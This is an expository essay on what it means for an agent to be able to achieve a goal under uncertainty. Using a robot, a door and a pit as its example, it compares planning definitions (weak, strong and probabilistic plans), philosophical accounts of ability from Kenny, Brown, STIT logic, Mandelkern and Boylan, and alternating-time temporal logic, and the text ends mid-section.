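# What it means for an AI agent to be able to achieve a goal under uncertainty

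## A basic model of agents, environments and goals

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, an agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person, a robot or a trained program. If every action had one known result, we could say that an agent is able to achieve a goal when some series of its actions ends in that goal. Under uncertainty, the same action may have different results, and logicians, planning researchers and philosophers have defined "can" in ways that disagree even on very small cases.

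For example, suppose a robot is outside a room and its task is to get inside. If it pushes the door, the door opens with probability 0.2 and the robot gets in. Otherwise nothing changes and it can act again. If it jumps, it lands inside with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into a pit it can't escape. A variant adds a ramp, which takes three moves and always gets the robot inside.

### States, actions and responses

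A state describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The robot example has three states: outside, inside and in the pit. The ramp adds two more, for a robot that is one or two moves up and can only keep climbing. An action is what the robot chooses in a state. Inside the room and in the pit, it has nothing left to choose, so the model gives it one idle action that leaves the state unchanged. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) do the same in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, because they require every state to have an available action.

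The environment is everything that affects the outcome and that the robot does not choose. This includes the latch, the slippery edge of the pit, and other agents. In De Giacomo and colleagues' example, a robot builds an arch out of blocks in a space it shares with a human, who may move blocks after each of the robot's actions. The human is part of the environment because the robot does not decide what the human does.

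Each outcome thus depends on both the agent and the environment. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2021) illustrate this with a coin flip in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*. The agent decides to flip the coin, and the environment's response is heads or tails. Likewise, the robot decides to jump, and the environment determines whether it lands or falls. The state, action and response together determine the next state, so the only remaining uncertainty is which response will occur.

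If each outcome were treated as a separate action, "jump and land" and "jump and fall", the robot would appear to choose between landing and falling, and it could trivially get in by choosing to land. De Giacomo and Lespérance consider this option for the coin and find it cumbersome, because it requires further machinery to represent that the agent cannot tell the two actions apart before it acts.

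They also place two conditions on responses. Whether an action is available must not depend on the response that follows it, and every available action must have at least one response. So a door can stay shut when the robot pushes it, but it cannot prevent the robot from pushing. A robot whose arm is tied up is in a different state, in which pushing is unavailable. De Giacomo and colleagues add that two different responses to the same action must lead to different states, so an agent that sees which state it has reached also knows how the environment responded.

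### Histories, strategies and policies

A history is the sequence of states and actions so far, ending in the present state. An example is "outside, push, outside, push, outside". A run is the full sequence of states and actions, which continues without end. A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it might face.

The rule has to use the history because the current state doesn't always contain enough information to choose the next action. For example, "push three times, then jump" is a sensible strategy, but each failed push leaves the robot in the same state, so it has to count its failures to know when to jump. Strategies that depend only on the current state, such as "always push" and "jump at once", are called memoryless strategies.

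In the version without a ramp, we can list every strategy. While the robot is outside, its history contains only failed pushes, since a successful push or any jump would have moved it elsewhere. Such histories differ only in their number of pushes. A strategy therefore just specifies how many failed pushes the robot makes before jumping, with never jumping as the limiting case. In the version with a ramp, the robot also chooses whether to jump or use the ramp when it stops pushing.

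The environment's responses can also follow a rule. Suppose that the door stays shut for two pushes and opens on the third, and that every jump fails. A robot that jumps only after five failed pushes gets inside on its third move, while a robot that jumps after one failed push ends up in the pit. Now suppose that the door never opens and every jump succeeds. Any robot that eventually jumps gets in, while one that pushes forever stays outside. De Giacomo and colleagues prove in general that one strategy for the agent and one rule for the environment together produce exactly one run. Definitions of ability differ largely in which environment rules a strategy has to work against.

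Finally, a policy is the rule that a particular agent actually follows. It may be random, as when a robot tosses a coin each time to decide between pushing and jumping. Much of the planning literature does not distinguish policies from strategies. For example, *Beyond strong-cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a policy as "aka strategy, plan". The difference hardly matters to someone designing a robot, who can install whichever strategy is best, but it matters a good deal to someone who has a finished robot or a trained network and wants to know what it can do.

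### Goals as sets of runs

The robot's goal was to be inside, but that doesn't specify by when or at what risk. Defining a goal means settling such questions, usually by saying which runs are acceptable. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) defines a goal this way, as a set of infinite runs. This definition covers goals such as reaching a state at some time, reaching it by a deadline, and keeping something true throughout.

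| Run | Inside at some time | Inside within two moves | Never in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First push fails, second works | yes | yes | yes |
| Jump succeeds | yes | yes | yes |
| Jump fails | no | no | no |
| Every push fails, forever | no | no | yes |
| Ramp | yes | no | yes |

The ramp is the safest way in, but it takes too long to meet a deadline of two moves. The robot that pushes forever without result never gets in, but it would achieve the goal of staying out of the pit. Once a robot is inside, an observer can confirm that it has permanently met the goal of getting in. Watching for a finite time can't confirm that it will never be in the pit, unless it has reached a place from which it cannot fall, as it has in this example.

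In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) build goals for AI agents from the same elements. Each basic goal specifies a set of target states and actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that must each have the right outcome, or find an engineer and report the fault. A run counts as a success if it contains either. These goals don't include keeping something true indefinitely, so "never be in the pit" is not among them.

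### Helpful, adversarial and neutral environments

With the goal in place, the remaining question is how to count the environment's responses, and here the same robot can receive opposite verdicts.

One can treat the environment as helpful, so that an agent can achieve a goal if some response, or series of responses, from the environment would bring success. Planning researchers call a plan of this kind a weak plan. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) describes it as one that achieves the goal when the environment "cooperates". A single push is a weak plan, and so is a jump.

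In an adversarial environment, a strategy has to succeed against every possible response. Pushing the door fails, however long the robot keeps at it, because the list of possible responses allows the door to stay shut every time. Jumping fails because of the pit, so only the ramp succeeds. Requiring a guarantee like this is reasonable when failure would have serious consequences or there is a real opponent, even if the door has no intentions. De Giacomo and Lespérance call the agent's choices "angelic" and the environment's "devilish". The agent needs only one good action at each point, while the environment may pick any response.

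The two treatments can lead to different routes to the same place. Banihashemi and colleagues give the example of a driver whose tyre may go flat on any stretch of road and who can repair it only where there is a spare. The short route has two stretches with no spare at the stop between them, so it works only if the tyre doesn't go flat on the first. A longer route of four stretches has a spare at every stop before the destination, so it works even if the tyre goes flat. An adversarial reading rules out the short route, even if flat tyres are very rare.

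Each treatment has an obvious weakness. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011), a paper on goals between the two extremes, describes a robot with such a poor grip that objects may keep slipping from its hand, so no plan can guarantee that it completes its task. The paper also calls weak plans too unreliable because they rest on overly optimistic assumptions about how actions turn out. A robot that "can" get in only in the sense that a jump might land is a bad choice for anyone who must not lose the robot.

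In the third treatment, the environment is neutral, meaning that its responses do not depend on the agent's aims and follow fixed probabilities, or at least some condition of fairness, e.g., that an outcome which is possible infinitely often happens infinitely often. This treatment uses the figures 0.2 and 0.9, which the other two ignored. Using them assumes that the chances are the same on the hundredth push as on the first, but a real latch may loosen with use, or jam. In *Beyond strong-cyclic*, Aminof and colleagues discuss a problem much like the robot's, with two actions, a goal state and a dead end, in which the chances may change with each time step.

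The probabilities are often unknown. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin mention that they can be hard to estimate or can change over time, and describe planners that then assume only that each possible outcome has a probability above zero. The robot would then know that a push may open the door and that a jump may end in the pit, but not that jumping is more likely to succeed on a single try.

### General and specific ability

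The robot at the door is ready to act, but people also ascribe abilities to agents who are in no position to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to do it. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, because she has the training and has served many times before.

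A robot in the pit is like the player without a racquet. It may be as good at opening doors as ever, but it cannot get into this room. In the model, a specific ability concerns one starting point, the agent's actual state and history. A general ability concerns a range of starting points, and anyone who claims one should say which range. The claim that a robot can open doors might cover all doors or only light ones in dry weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Simon Kittle draws a separate distinction for this, between global abilities, which an agent can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and local ones.

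Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more fundamental. On one account, a specific ability is a general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. John Maier has suggested instead that having a general ability means having the specific one under a certain range of circumstances. The model fits Maier's account more readily because it starts with what an agent can achieve from a single state and can then be applied to other states, though this convenience hardly settles the disagreement.

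Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Building a ramp changes nothing inside the robot, so its narrow abilities stay the same, but the robot now has a sure way in.

### A possible strategy and an actual policy

Suppose a robot in front of the ramp has a policy of pushing the door forever. A strategy that is certain to work exists, but this robot will not follow it. Whether the robot can get in depends on what "can" means, and De Giacomo and Lespérance define two senses separately. In the first, an agent can force a goal if some strategy achieves it however the environment responds. This is true of the robot because the ramp is available. In the second, an agent can force the goal by following a given strategy, which is false when that strategy is to push the door forever.

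If a robot's policy succeeds, then some strategy also succeeds under the same treatment of the environment. This holds even for a random policy, which amounts to a mixture of strategies, because the best of them does at least as well as the mixture. But if the policy fails, we can infer very little about what a better one could have done with the same body at the same door.

We can connect the two readings by measuring an agent against the best available strategy. Richens and colleagues define an agent's failure rate as at most δ if, for every goal up to some level of complexity, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Suppose the goal is to be inside after the next move. The best strategy is to jump, which succeeds with a chance of 0.9. A robot that pushes has a chance of 0.2, about 22 per cent of the best, so its δ for this goal is at least about 0.78.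 Richens and colleagues' main theorem is that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its environment. The theorem does not apply to the robot, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and the pit violates that assumption.

Requiring a single δ for all goals is demanding when an agent's skills are uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) defines guarantees for specific sets of goals instead, because general agents do not perform uniformly across tasks. This seems right even in the small example, where the robot that always pushes does very badly under a deadline of one move but always stays out of the pit.

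### Can the robot get in?

The question has no single answer yet. Without the ramp, the answer is yes if one helpful response from the environment is enough, and no if the robot must succeed against every response. If the environment instead responds at random, the answer depends on the deadline and on what probability of success counts as enough. With the ramp, there is a way to guarantee success, but a robot that only ever pushes won't use it.

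On the most permissive view, an agent is able to achieve a goal if it could possibly succeed, but then a lucky jump proves ability as well as a skilled one does. A stricter view requires a strategy that works whatever the environment does. If the environment's responses are random, ability depends on the probability of success under the best strategy. Some planning researchers require less than a guarantee, e.g., that the robot never eliminates its own last chance of getting in, or that no other strategy would serve it better. On another view, having a winning strategy is not enough if the robot cannot tell which strategy it is, e.g., because it does not know where the ramp is. For a trained model, one can assess what its own policy achieves with suitable instructions, tools and time, rather than what it could have achieved by following other strategies.

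## Whether a lucky success shows ability

Suppose the robot jumps and happens to land inside the room. Some philosophers would conclude that it was able to get in, while others would say that a lucky jump doesn't show this. Their dispute is about people, and it concerns two claims that both sound right: anyone who does something is able to do it, and people are able to do only what is under their control. Mandelkern points out in *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024) that these can't both be true, because people sometimes do things that are not under their control.

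His main example is Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Suppose she aims for the bullseye and hits it. She was able to hit it on that throw if success entails ability, but not if ability requires control, because she had hardly any control over where the dart landed.

Both sides agree that one hit does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. They disagree only about specific ability, i.e. whether she could hit the bullseye on that throw. They also agree that she had control in a very weak sense, since it was up to her whether to try. The control in dispute is the stronger kind that a good player has and Susie lacks.

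### Why both claims are attractive

Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* gives two observations in favour of the success principle, which says that success entails ability. First, once a terrible player has hit the bullseye, we have to concede that she was able to hit it on that throw. Second, before the throw, it sounds absurd for her to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will", or even "but I might". The principle easily explains both observations.

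But claims of ability seem much stronger when the outcome is still open. Someone who looks at a rising wave and says "I can surf that" is claiming more than that she might stay on the board by luck. Boylan calls this the control intuition. If she meant only that she might get lucky, a friend who followed her into the water because of what she said could fairly complain.

### The possibility analysis and Kenny's objections

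The simplest theory on which success entails ability treats ability as a kind of possibility. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go, much like runs in the robot example. David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, among others, defended versions of the following condition:

*S can do A in world w if and only if S does A in some world accessible from w.*

The accessible worlds are those where the relevant facts about the agent's constitution and circumstances are the same as in the actual world. An agent can do something if it does it in at least one of these worlds, just as a weak plan needs only one favourable outcome. A penguin can't fly because its constitution rules out flying in every accessible world, while an unimpeded swallow can. The actual world is itself accessible, so agents can do whatever they actually do.

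In the 1970s Anthony Kenny objected that if ability were a kind of possibility, it would obey the logical laws of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two laws that he thought ability violates. With ◇ for "it is possible that", or here "the agent can bring it about that", they are:

- Success: A → ◇A
- Distribution: ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

Kenny gave two counterexamples to the success law. In the first, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime but cannot repeat it. The second was his own inability to spell "seize". He guessed the order of the vowels and got it right half the time, and he took each correct guess to be a case of spelling the word without being able to. Mandelkern notes that the darts player may lack only a general ability, which nobody disputes. The spelling example is the better objection because it concerns what Kenny could do on each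 particular occasion.

Kenny used a pack of cards to argue against the distribution law. With the cards face down, he can meet a request for a card that is either red or black, since any card will do. But he can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black one either.

A logician could easily accept the objection to the success law. That law depends on every world being accessible from itself, and K, the weakest standard modal logic, does not assume this. But the distribution law is a theorem even of K. Suppose a person can draw a card that is red or black. Then there is an accessible world in which she draws one, and in that world the card is either red or black. If it is red, she can draw a red card, because one accessible world in which she does so is enough for ability. If it is black, she can likewise draw a black card. The proof uses only the assumption that one suitable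 world is enough, so changing which worlds are accessible would not block it. Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility at all.

Susie is also a problem for the analysis. A bullseye is clearly compatible with her constitution and circumstances, so on the analysis it should be clearly true that she can hit one on this throw. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, report that this seems neither clearly true nor clearly false. They consider counting only the worlds in which things go normally, but Susie can certainly say "The world is everything that is the case", which would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting a bullseye.

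### An option that succeeds in every outcome

Mark Brown kept possible worlds but gave up the assumption that one world is enough. In *On the logic of ability* (1988), he relates each world to sets of worlds, or clusters, and gives this condition:

*X can bring it about that A, in world w, if and only if there is a cluster relevant to w such that A is true in every world in it.*

We can think of a cluster as all the outcomes that one of the agent's options leaves open. Ability then requires some option that achieves the goal in all the outcomes it leaves open. This condition combines the "some" of possibility, applied to options, with the "all" of necessity, applied to outcomes. Logics of games contain an operator of the same form, which is true when some choice by the agent achieves the goal however the other players respond.

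This account gives the results Kenny wanted in his examples. If a person draws from a face-down pack, she draws a red card in some worlds in that option's cluster and a black card in the others, so she can draw a red or black card. But no option's cluster contains only red draws or only black draws. She therefore has neither the ability to draw a red card nor the ability to draw a black one, and distribution fails. Similarly, a hopeless darts player has no option that guarantees hitting the bull. The player lacks the ability to hit it even if the actual throw does, so the success law fails too.

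STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", reaches a similar result from a theory of branching time. John Horty and Nuel Belnap developed a well-known version in 1995. At each moment, several complete courses of events are still possible, which we can again call runs. The agent's choices at that moment divide these runs into groups, so by choosing she selects a group, but she can't select a single run within it. The truth conditions are:

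- On a given run, the agent sees to it that A if and only if A holds on every run in the group that her choice selects.
- The agent is able to see to it that A if and only if, on at least one run that is possible at that moment, she sees to it that A.

In the "deliberative" version, seeing to it that A also requires A to fail on at least one possible run. This rules out seeing to something that would have happened anyway. A person who must draw a card therefore does not see to it that the card is red or black, since every run has that result. If she can refuse to draw, she does see to it by drawing. Kenny speaks of picking out a card on request, so presumably he could refuse. In both versions, she can't see to it that the card is red.

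With or without the ramp, these conditions lead to the same conclusions about the robot's ability as assuming an adversarial environment would, even though Brown and the STIT logicians did not assume an opponent.

These conditions have a problem with negated ability claims. No option guarantees Susie a bullseye, so under them she can't hit one, even if she is about to. It would then be perfectly acceptable to say "She can't, but she will." We could rule this out by assuming that the agent always has an option that fixes every detail of what actually happens, but Boylan shows that this assumption also brings back the success principle.

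"Cannot but" raises a similar difficulty. "I cannot but eat another cookie" means that the speaker is unable to avoid eating another one. If avoiding something requires an option that rules it out, then an agent "cannot but" do anything that all her options leave open. In a case adapted from one of Boylan's examples, a darts player never misses the board but regularly hits the bottom half when she aims for the top, and the top when she aims for the bottom. If she has to throw, none of her options rules out either half. So she cannot but hit the top and cannot but hit the bottom, although a single dart can't do both. Brown accepted that this counterpart of "can" is as weak as "might", which Mandelkern and colleagues find implausible.

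### What would happen if the agent tried

An older approach, going back to David Hume, explains ability by what would happen if the agent tried:

*S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.*

A common way to make this precise comes from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. Of the worlds where S tries to do A, we take the one most similar to the actual world and ask whether S does A there. This fits our uncertainty about Susie quite well, because it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, or that she can hit it.

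A well-known objection concerns agents who cannot try. In an example from Keith Lehrer, a man is offered a bowl of red sweets but has such a phobia of them that nothing could get him to take one. If he tried, he would presumably succeed, because in the most similar world where he tries, he doesn't have the phobia. So the conditional is true, yet he seems unable to take a sweet. Likewise, a man in a coma would walk if he tried, because he would then be conscious, but he isn't able to walk.

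An agent can also have an ability when the conditional "if he tried, he would succeed" is false. A healthy person can breathe normally for five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. Or suppose a lift has crossed wires, so that the button for the second floor leads to the third and vice versa. A passenger who doesn't know this would fail to reach the second floor if she tried, but she would get there if she tried to reach the third.

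Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by allowing the agent to try something else:

*S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B.*

The lift passenger can get to the second floor because she can try to go to the third. The healthy man can breathe normally because he would do so if he sat down to work on a paper. Roughly, an action is practically available if the agent could reasonably choose it in order to do or avoid A. The agent usually needs to know whether the action would bring A about, though one can also judge availability by facts the agent doesn't know.

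The man with the phobia could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so that action is not available to him and he lacks the ability. But this verdict depends entirely on availability, and the conditional plays no part in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that practical availability is itself a notion of what an agent is able to do, so the theory of ability remains incomplete. Mandelkern and colleagues accept some circularity because they want to clarify claims of ability, not reduce them to something else.

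Their account also gives a different reply to Kenny. If someone drew a card, it would be red or it would be black, so either she can draw a red card or she can draw a black one. There may be no fact about which until she draws. On this view, Kenny was right that we cannot affirm either ability, but that doesn't make both claims false. The success principle also holds, provided that whatever an agent actually tries counts as available. If Susie tries to hit the bullseye and does, the most similar world in which she tries is the actual one, and she succeeds there.

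People also say that a lift can carry three thousand pounds, though a lift doesn't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that whoever loads and operates the lift is the one trying. The question of what counts as trying also arises for trained models.

### A good enough chance

An account of ability can require that the agent succeed often enough, which is more than a single possible success but less than a guarantee. According to Mandelkern, Malte Willer (2021) suggests that to be able to do something is to have a good chance of succeeding if one tries. Romy Jaster (2020) holds a related view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a person has an ability if and only if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

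These views agree with Kenny about the cards only if the threshold is above one half. The chance of drawing a red card is one half, as is the chance of drawing a black one, and the chance of drawing one or the other is 1. With a threshold above one half, the person is able to draw a red or black card, but she lacks the ability to draw a red card and the ability to draw a black one. With a threshold of one half or lower, she has all three abilities. Kenny spells "seize" correctly half the time, so these views also count him as able to spell it unless the threshold is above one half.

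If ability requires only a chance of success above some threshold, a good golfer who misses an easy putt may still have been able to make it. Brown's condition rules this out if every swing leaves some chance of a miss. But the right threshold seems to vary with the task. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss the basketball player Stephen Curry, who in many contexts counts as able to make a difficult three-point shot even if he might miss most such shots. They treat this mainly as a claim about general ability, for which the required proportion of successes depends on context. A claim based on a threshold is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies the threshold and which situations count.

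### Before and after the outcome

Mandelkern and Boylan wrote *Agentive Modals* together but now disagree about the success principle, which says that success entails ability. Boylan rejects it because of the player who always hits the board but can't control which half. She knows that she will hit the top or the bottom. If success entailed ability, it would follow that she can hit the top or that she can hit the bottom, and Boylan thinks neither is true. The conclusion seems even less plausible if we divide the board into a million tiny regions. The dart will land in at least one of them, so the principle would imply that there is a particular tiny region she can hit.

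But Boylan also wants to explain why "I can't, but I will" sounds absurd and why a past success seems to prove a past ability. His solution allows claims of ability to be neither true nor false:

- "S can do A" is true if some available option settles that S does A.
- It is false if every available option settles that S does not do A.
- Otherwise it is indeterminate.

An expert with one completely reliable shot can hit the bullseye, and a player whose every throw misses the board can't. For a player in between, whose throws might or might not hit the bullseye, it is indeterminate whether she can. Success therefore doesn't strictly entail ability for Boylan, because it may be true that she will hit the top half of the board while it is indeterminate whether she can. But if it is true that she can't, every option rules out success, so she won't succeed.

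A past success shows that the agent was able to succeed, even if this was indeterminate beforehand. Before the dart player throws, several outcomes are open. Once her dart has hit the top half of the board, it is settled that she took one of the options available to her and that she hit the top half by taking it. We can then truly say that she was able to hit it. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether the robot can get in on its next push, but if the door opens, we can say afterwards that it was able to.

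This is an attractive account of how people talk, but it implies that a claim that was indeterminate on Monday can be true of Monday when made on Tuesday. Philosophers have long discussed the same pattern in predictions, such as Aristotle's "there will be a sea battle tomorrow". Santorio, in *Ability modals as causal modals*, doubts the past-tense evidence for another reason. In many languages, some past-tense forms of "was able to" imply that the person did the thing, so the inference from past success to past ability may reflect grammar more than ability.

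Santorio has his own argument against the success principle. Suppose Maria will hit the target on this throw by sheer luck. Since she will hit it, the success principle implies that she is able to hit it. The principle would therefore make it a logical truth that if Maria will hit the target by sheer luck, she is able to hit it. Santorio denies that this is a logical truth.

According to Mandelkern, both Santorio and Boylan make control a presupposition of ability claims, meaning that a speaker takes it for granted whether asserting or denying the claim. For example, "he has stopped smoking" and "he hasn't stopped smoking" both presuppose that he used to smoke. On this view, if Susie has no control over hitting the bullseye, neither "she can" nor "she can't" is a proper thing to say. This would explain why "she can't, but she might" sounds wrong even if the success principle is false. Boylan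 leaves open whether the indeterminacy in his account comes from a presupposition.

The table gives the verdicts before anyone throws, draws or moves. In the table, the person with the cards may refuse to draw, and the robot has one move and no ramp.

| Account | Susie can hit this bullseye | She can draw a red card | She can draw a red or black card | The robot can get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
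| Possibility | true | true | true | true |
| Brown, STIT | false | false | true | false |
| Conditional, as repaired | indeterminate | indeterminate | true | indeterminate |
| Threshold of 0.6 | false | false | true | true, by jumping |
| Boylan | indeterminate | indeterminate | true | indeterminate |

The repaired conditional analysis and Boylan's account agree in every column, but Mandelkern and colleagues accept that at least one of "she can draw a red card" and "she can draw a black card" must be true, while Boylan does not.

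### Mandelkern's probability judgments

Since people disagree about whether Susie can hit the bullseye, Mandelkern asks instead how likely it is that she can. He describes three cases:

- Susie, who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, will throw at 3 pm. The chance that she will be able to hit it seems to be 0.1 per cent.
- Ludwig is about to audition with Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata. If he has a 20 per cent chance of playing it through without an error if he tries, the chance that he can do so seems to be 20 per cent.
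- Ginger is about to take a free throw in basketball, and recently she has made 10 per cent of them. The chance that she can make this one seems to be 10 per cent.

If ability required control, these answers would be hard to explain. We know that Susie lacks control over hitting the bullseye, so the chance that she is able to hit it should be zero. It should also be wrong to say that she *might* be able to hit it, but that seems clearly right. Saying that ability claims presuppose control doesn't explain the answers either. If Liam has never missed a rent payment, it makes no sense to ask for the chance that he will miss another one, and anyone pressed for an answer would say zero. But it does make sense to ask for the chance that Susie is able to hit the bullseye. And if we ignored the presupposition and asked only for the chance that a bullseye is possible, the answer would be 100 per cent.

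People who give these answers may be estimating the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye, rather than the chance that she *can*. Mandelkern tests this with cases in which the two chances differ. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that Susie throws, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1 per cent. Similarly, if a coach has a 20 per cent chance of choosing Ginger to take the free throw, the chance that Ginger will score is 2 per cent, but the chance that she can score is still 10 per cent.

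According to the success principle, trying to do something and succeeding entails being able to do it. If that is true, the chance that someone can do a thing must be at least as high as the chance that she tries and succeeds, because a claim is at least as probable as any claim that entails it. This pattern holds in all of Mandelkern's cases. It doesn't prove the principle, since one claim can be more probable than another without following from it, but Mandelkern thinks the entailment is a good explanation of the pattern.

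He treats Kenny's card example the same way. If someone is trying to draw a red card, there seems to be a 50 per cent chance that she can. We shouldn't assert that she can, but only because a 50 per cent chance is too low to justify asserting it. If Kenny were right that the claim is false, the chance that she can would be zero.

The numbers also support some kind of conditional analysis over the possibility analysis. A bullseye is certainly possible for Susie, so on the possibility analysis the chance that she can hit one should be close to 100 per cent. In Mandelkern's examples, the chance that someone can do something equals the chance that they do it, given that they try. He regards this as a default with exceptions, such as the crossed wires and the man who can't breathe normally when he tries.

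Mandelkern admits that the repaired conditional analysis doesn't perfectly match the probabilities people assign to claims about ability. Suppose Ann has two shuffled packs and may draw one card from either without looking. The chance that she can draw a club seems to be 1/4. But if her options are to draw from the first pack or from the second, the analysis requires only that at least one of them would produce a club, and the chance of that is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16. Nobody seems to understand the question that way. Mandelkern suspects that the mismatch comes from how people judge complicated conditionals, but he isn't certain that the analysis can be defended.

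The robot example has the same problem. Suppose the robot has one move, and whether the door would open is independent of whether a jump would land. The chance that at least one action would get it in is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18, or 0.92. But the robot can take only one of them, so 0.92 overstates its chance of getting in, which is at most 0.9 under any strategy.

### What defenders of control can answer

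A defender of control could say that people's probability judgments are mistaken, as they often are. Mandelkern replies that standard errors, such as ignoring base rates, tend to disappear when someone explains them, and he sees no comparable way to persuade people to give up the 0.1 per cent judgment. He adds that judging that Susie *might* be able to hit the bullseye involves no arithmetic.

A more promising answer is that "able" has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple ability, which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die has, and intentional ability, which requires some control. The probability judgments might concern only simple ability. Mandelkern objects that if one sense required control, "there's no chance that Susie will be able to hit it, but she might hit it" should have a coherent reading, and he can't hear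 one. This is some evidence about the English word, but it doesn't show that intentional ability is unimportant, since someone choosing a darts team will care about it whatever the word means.

Defenders could also say that people asked "what is the chance that she can?" instead answer how likely she would be to succeed if she tried. The cases with Ginger and the coach show that people aren't simply estimating whether she will score, but they don't rule out this substitution. Mandelkern would presumably reply that it isn't a substitution, because "she can" means roughly that she would succeed if she tried. Both sides predict the same numbers, so the numbers can't be used to choose between them.

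Boylan might also reply that people happily give a 50 per cent chance to "the coin will land heads", even if they think nothing yet settles how it will land. They might likewise give a 0.1 per cent chance that a still indeterminate claim of ability will turn out to have been true. This reply works well for Susie if she throws, but less well for a shot that nobody takes, because then no outcome ever settles whether the claim was true. Mandelkern thinks there is still a 10 per cent chance that Ginger was able to make such a shot, but he describes judgments about this case as somewhat marginal.

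His evidence is also fairly thin. The numbers come from his own intuitions, which he says match his "informal polling", and from the judgments of a few speakers of Hindi and French. He reports no controlled survey, and people who learned the cases from a philosopher may not answer as others would. Kenny's verdicts rest on intuition too, so the thin evidence is a reason to treat the dispute as open rather than to prefer Kenny.

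Mandelkern's conclusion is narrow, since he grants that general ability very plausibly involves control, and that we may often need to know that an agent has control before we can know, or properly assert, that she has a specific ability. So he and his opponents would give much the same advice to anyone thinking of relying on Susie. They can also agree that she has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the bullseye if she tries. Mandelkern takes this to be the probability that she is able to hit it on this throw, whereas a defender of a threshold would say it shows how far she is from being able to.

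## Ability as a strategy that works whatever the environment does

In Mark Brown's logic of ability, an agent can do something if one of its options succeeds in every outcome that the option leaves open. This condition suits a single choice, such as drawing a card, but most goals take several moves, and the right move often depends on how the environment responded to earlier ones. Computer scientists therefore apply the same condition to whole strategies. On their view, an agent can achieve a goal if it has a strategy that reaches the goal however the environment responds. We can call such a goal enforceable.

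### Alternating-time temporal logic

The best-known logic of forcing is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Earlier temporal logics could express that all runs of a system have some property, or that at least one does. This is enough for a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. But a robot or a web server also interacts with an environment, so its designers need to know whether it can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment does.

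An ATL model is a game. In every state each player has at least one move, and the moves of all the players together determine the next state. A player can be an agent, a component of a machine or the environment as a whole. A strategy for a player gives a move for every finite sequence of states. Once a group of players, or coalition, has settled on a strategy for each member, several runs usually remain possible, because the other players can still move as they like. These runs are the outcomes of the coalition's joint strategy. For each coalition A, the logic has an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which combines with expressions about time as follows:

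- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true in a state if and only if A has a joint strategy such that φ holds at the next state in all its outcomes.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true in a state if and only if A has a joint strategy such that φ holds at every state in all its outcomes.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ is true in a state if and only if A has a joint strategy such that every outcome reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds at all the states before it.

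Another operator, F, means "now or at some later time". We can define it from U by choosing a φ that is always true. A coalition may have a single member, so the same conditions cover what one agent can do alone. In the robot example the players are the robot and the environment, and the formula

*⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F inside*

reads: "The robot has a strategy such that, whatever the environment does, the robot is inside now or at some later time."

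By changing the coalition, we get other senses of "can". If it contains all the players, nobody is left to interfere, so the formula is true as soon as one run succeeds. If it is empty, the formula is true only if every run succeeds, whatever anyone does. For a robot that is standing outside, the verdicts are:

| Formula | Without the ramp | With the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨robot, environment⟩⟩F inside | true | true |
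| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F inside | false | true |
| ⟨⟨no one⟩⟩F inside | false | false |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G not in the pit | true | true |

Alur and colleagues use "collaborative possibility" for the claim that agents can reach a goal if they all cooperate, and "adversarial possibility" for the claim that an agent can reach it no matter what the others do. They show with a real case that engineers can easily check the wrong one. The designers of a multiprocessor computer wanted to verify that no processor could ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The older logic they used let them express only that the processors could always cooperate so that a given processor would eventually read and write. With ATL, they could have required that this processor can read and write no matter what the others do, which is closer to what they wanted.

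### What a coalition can do

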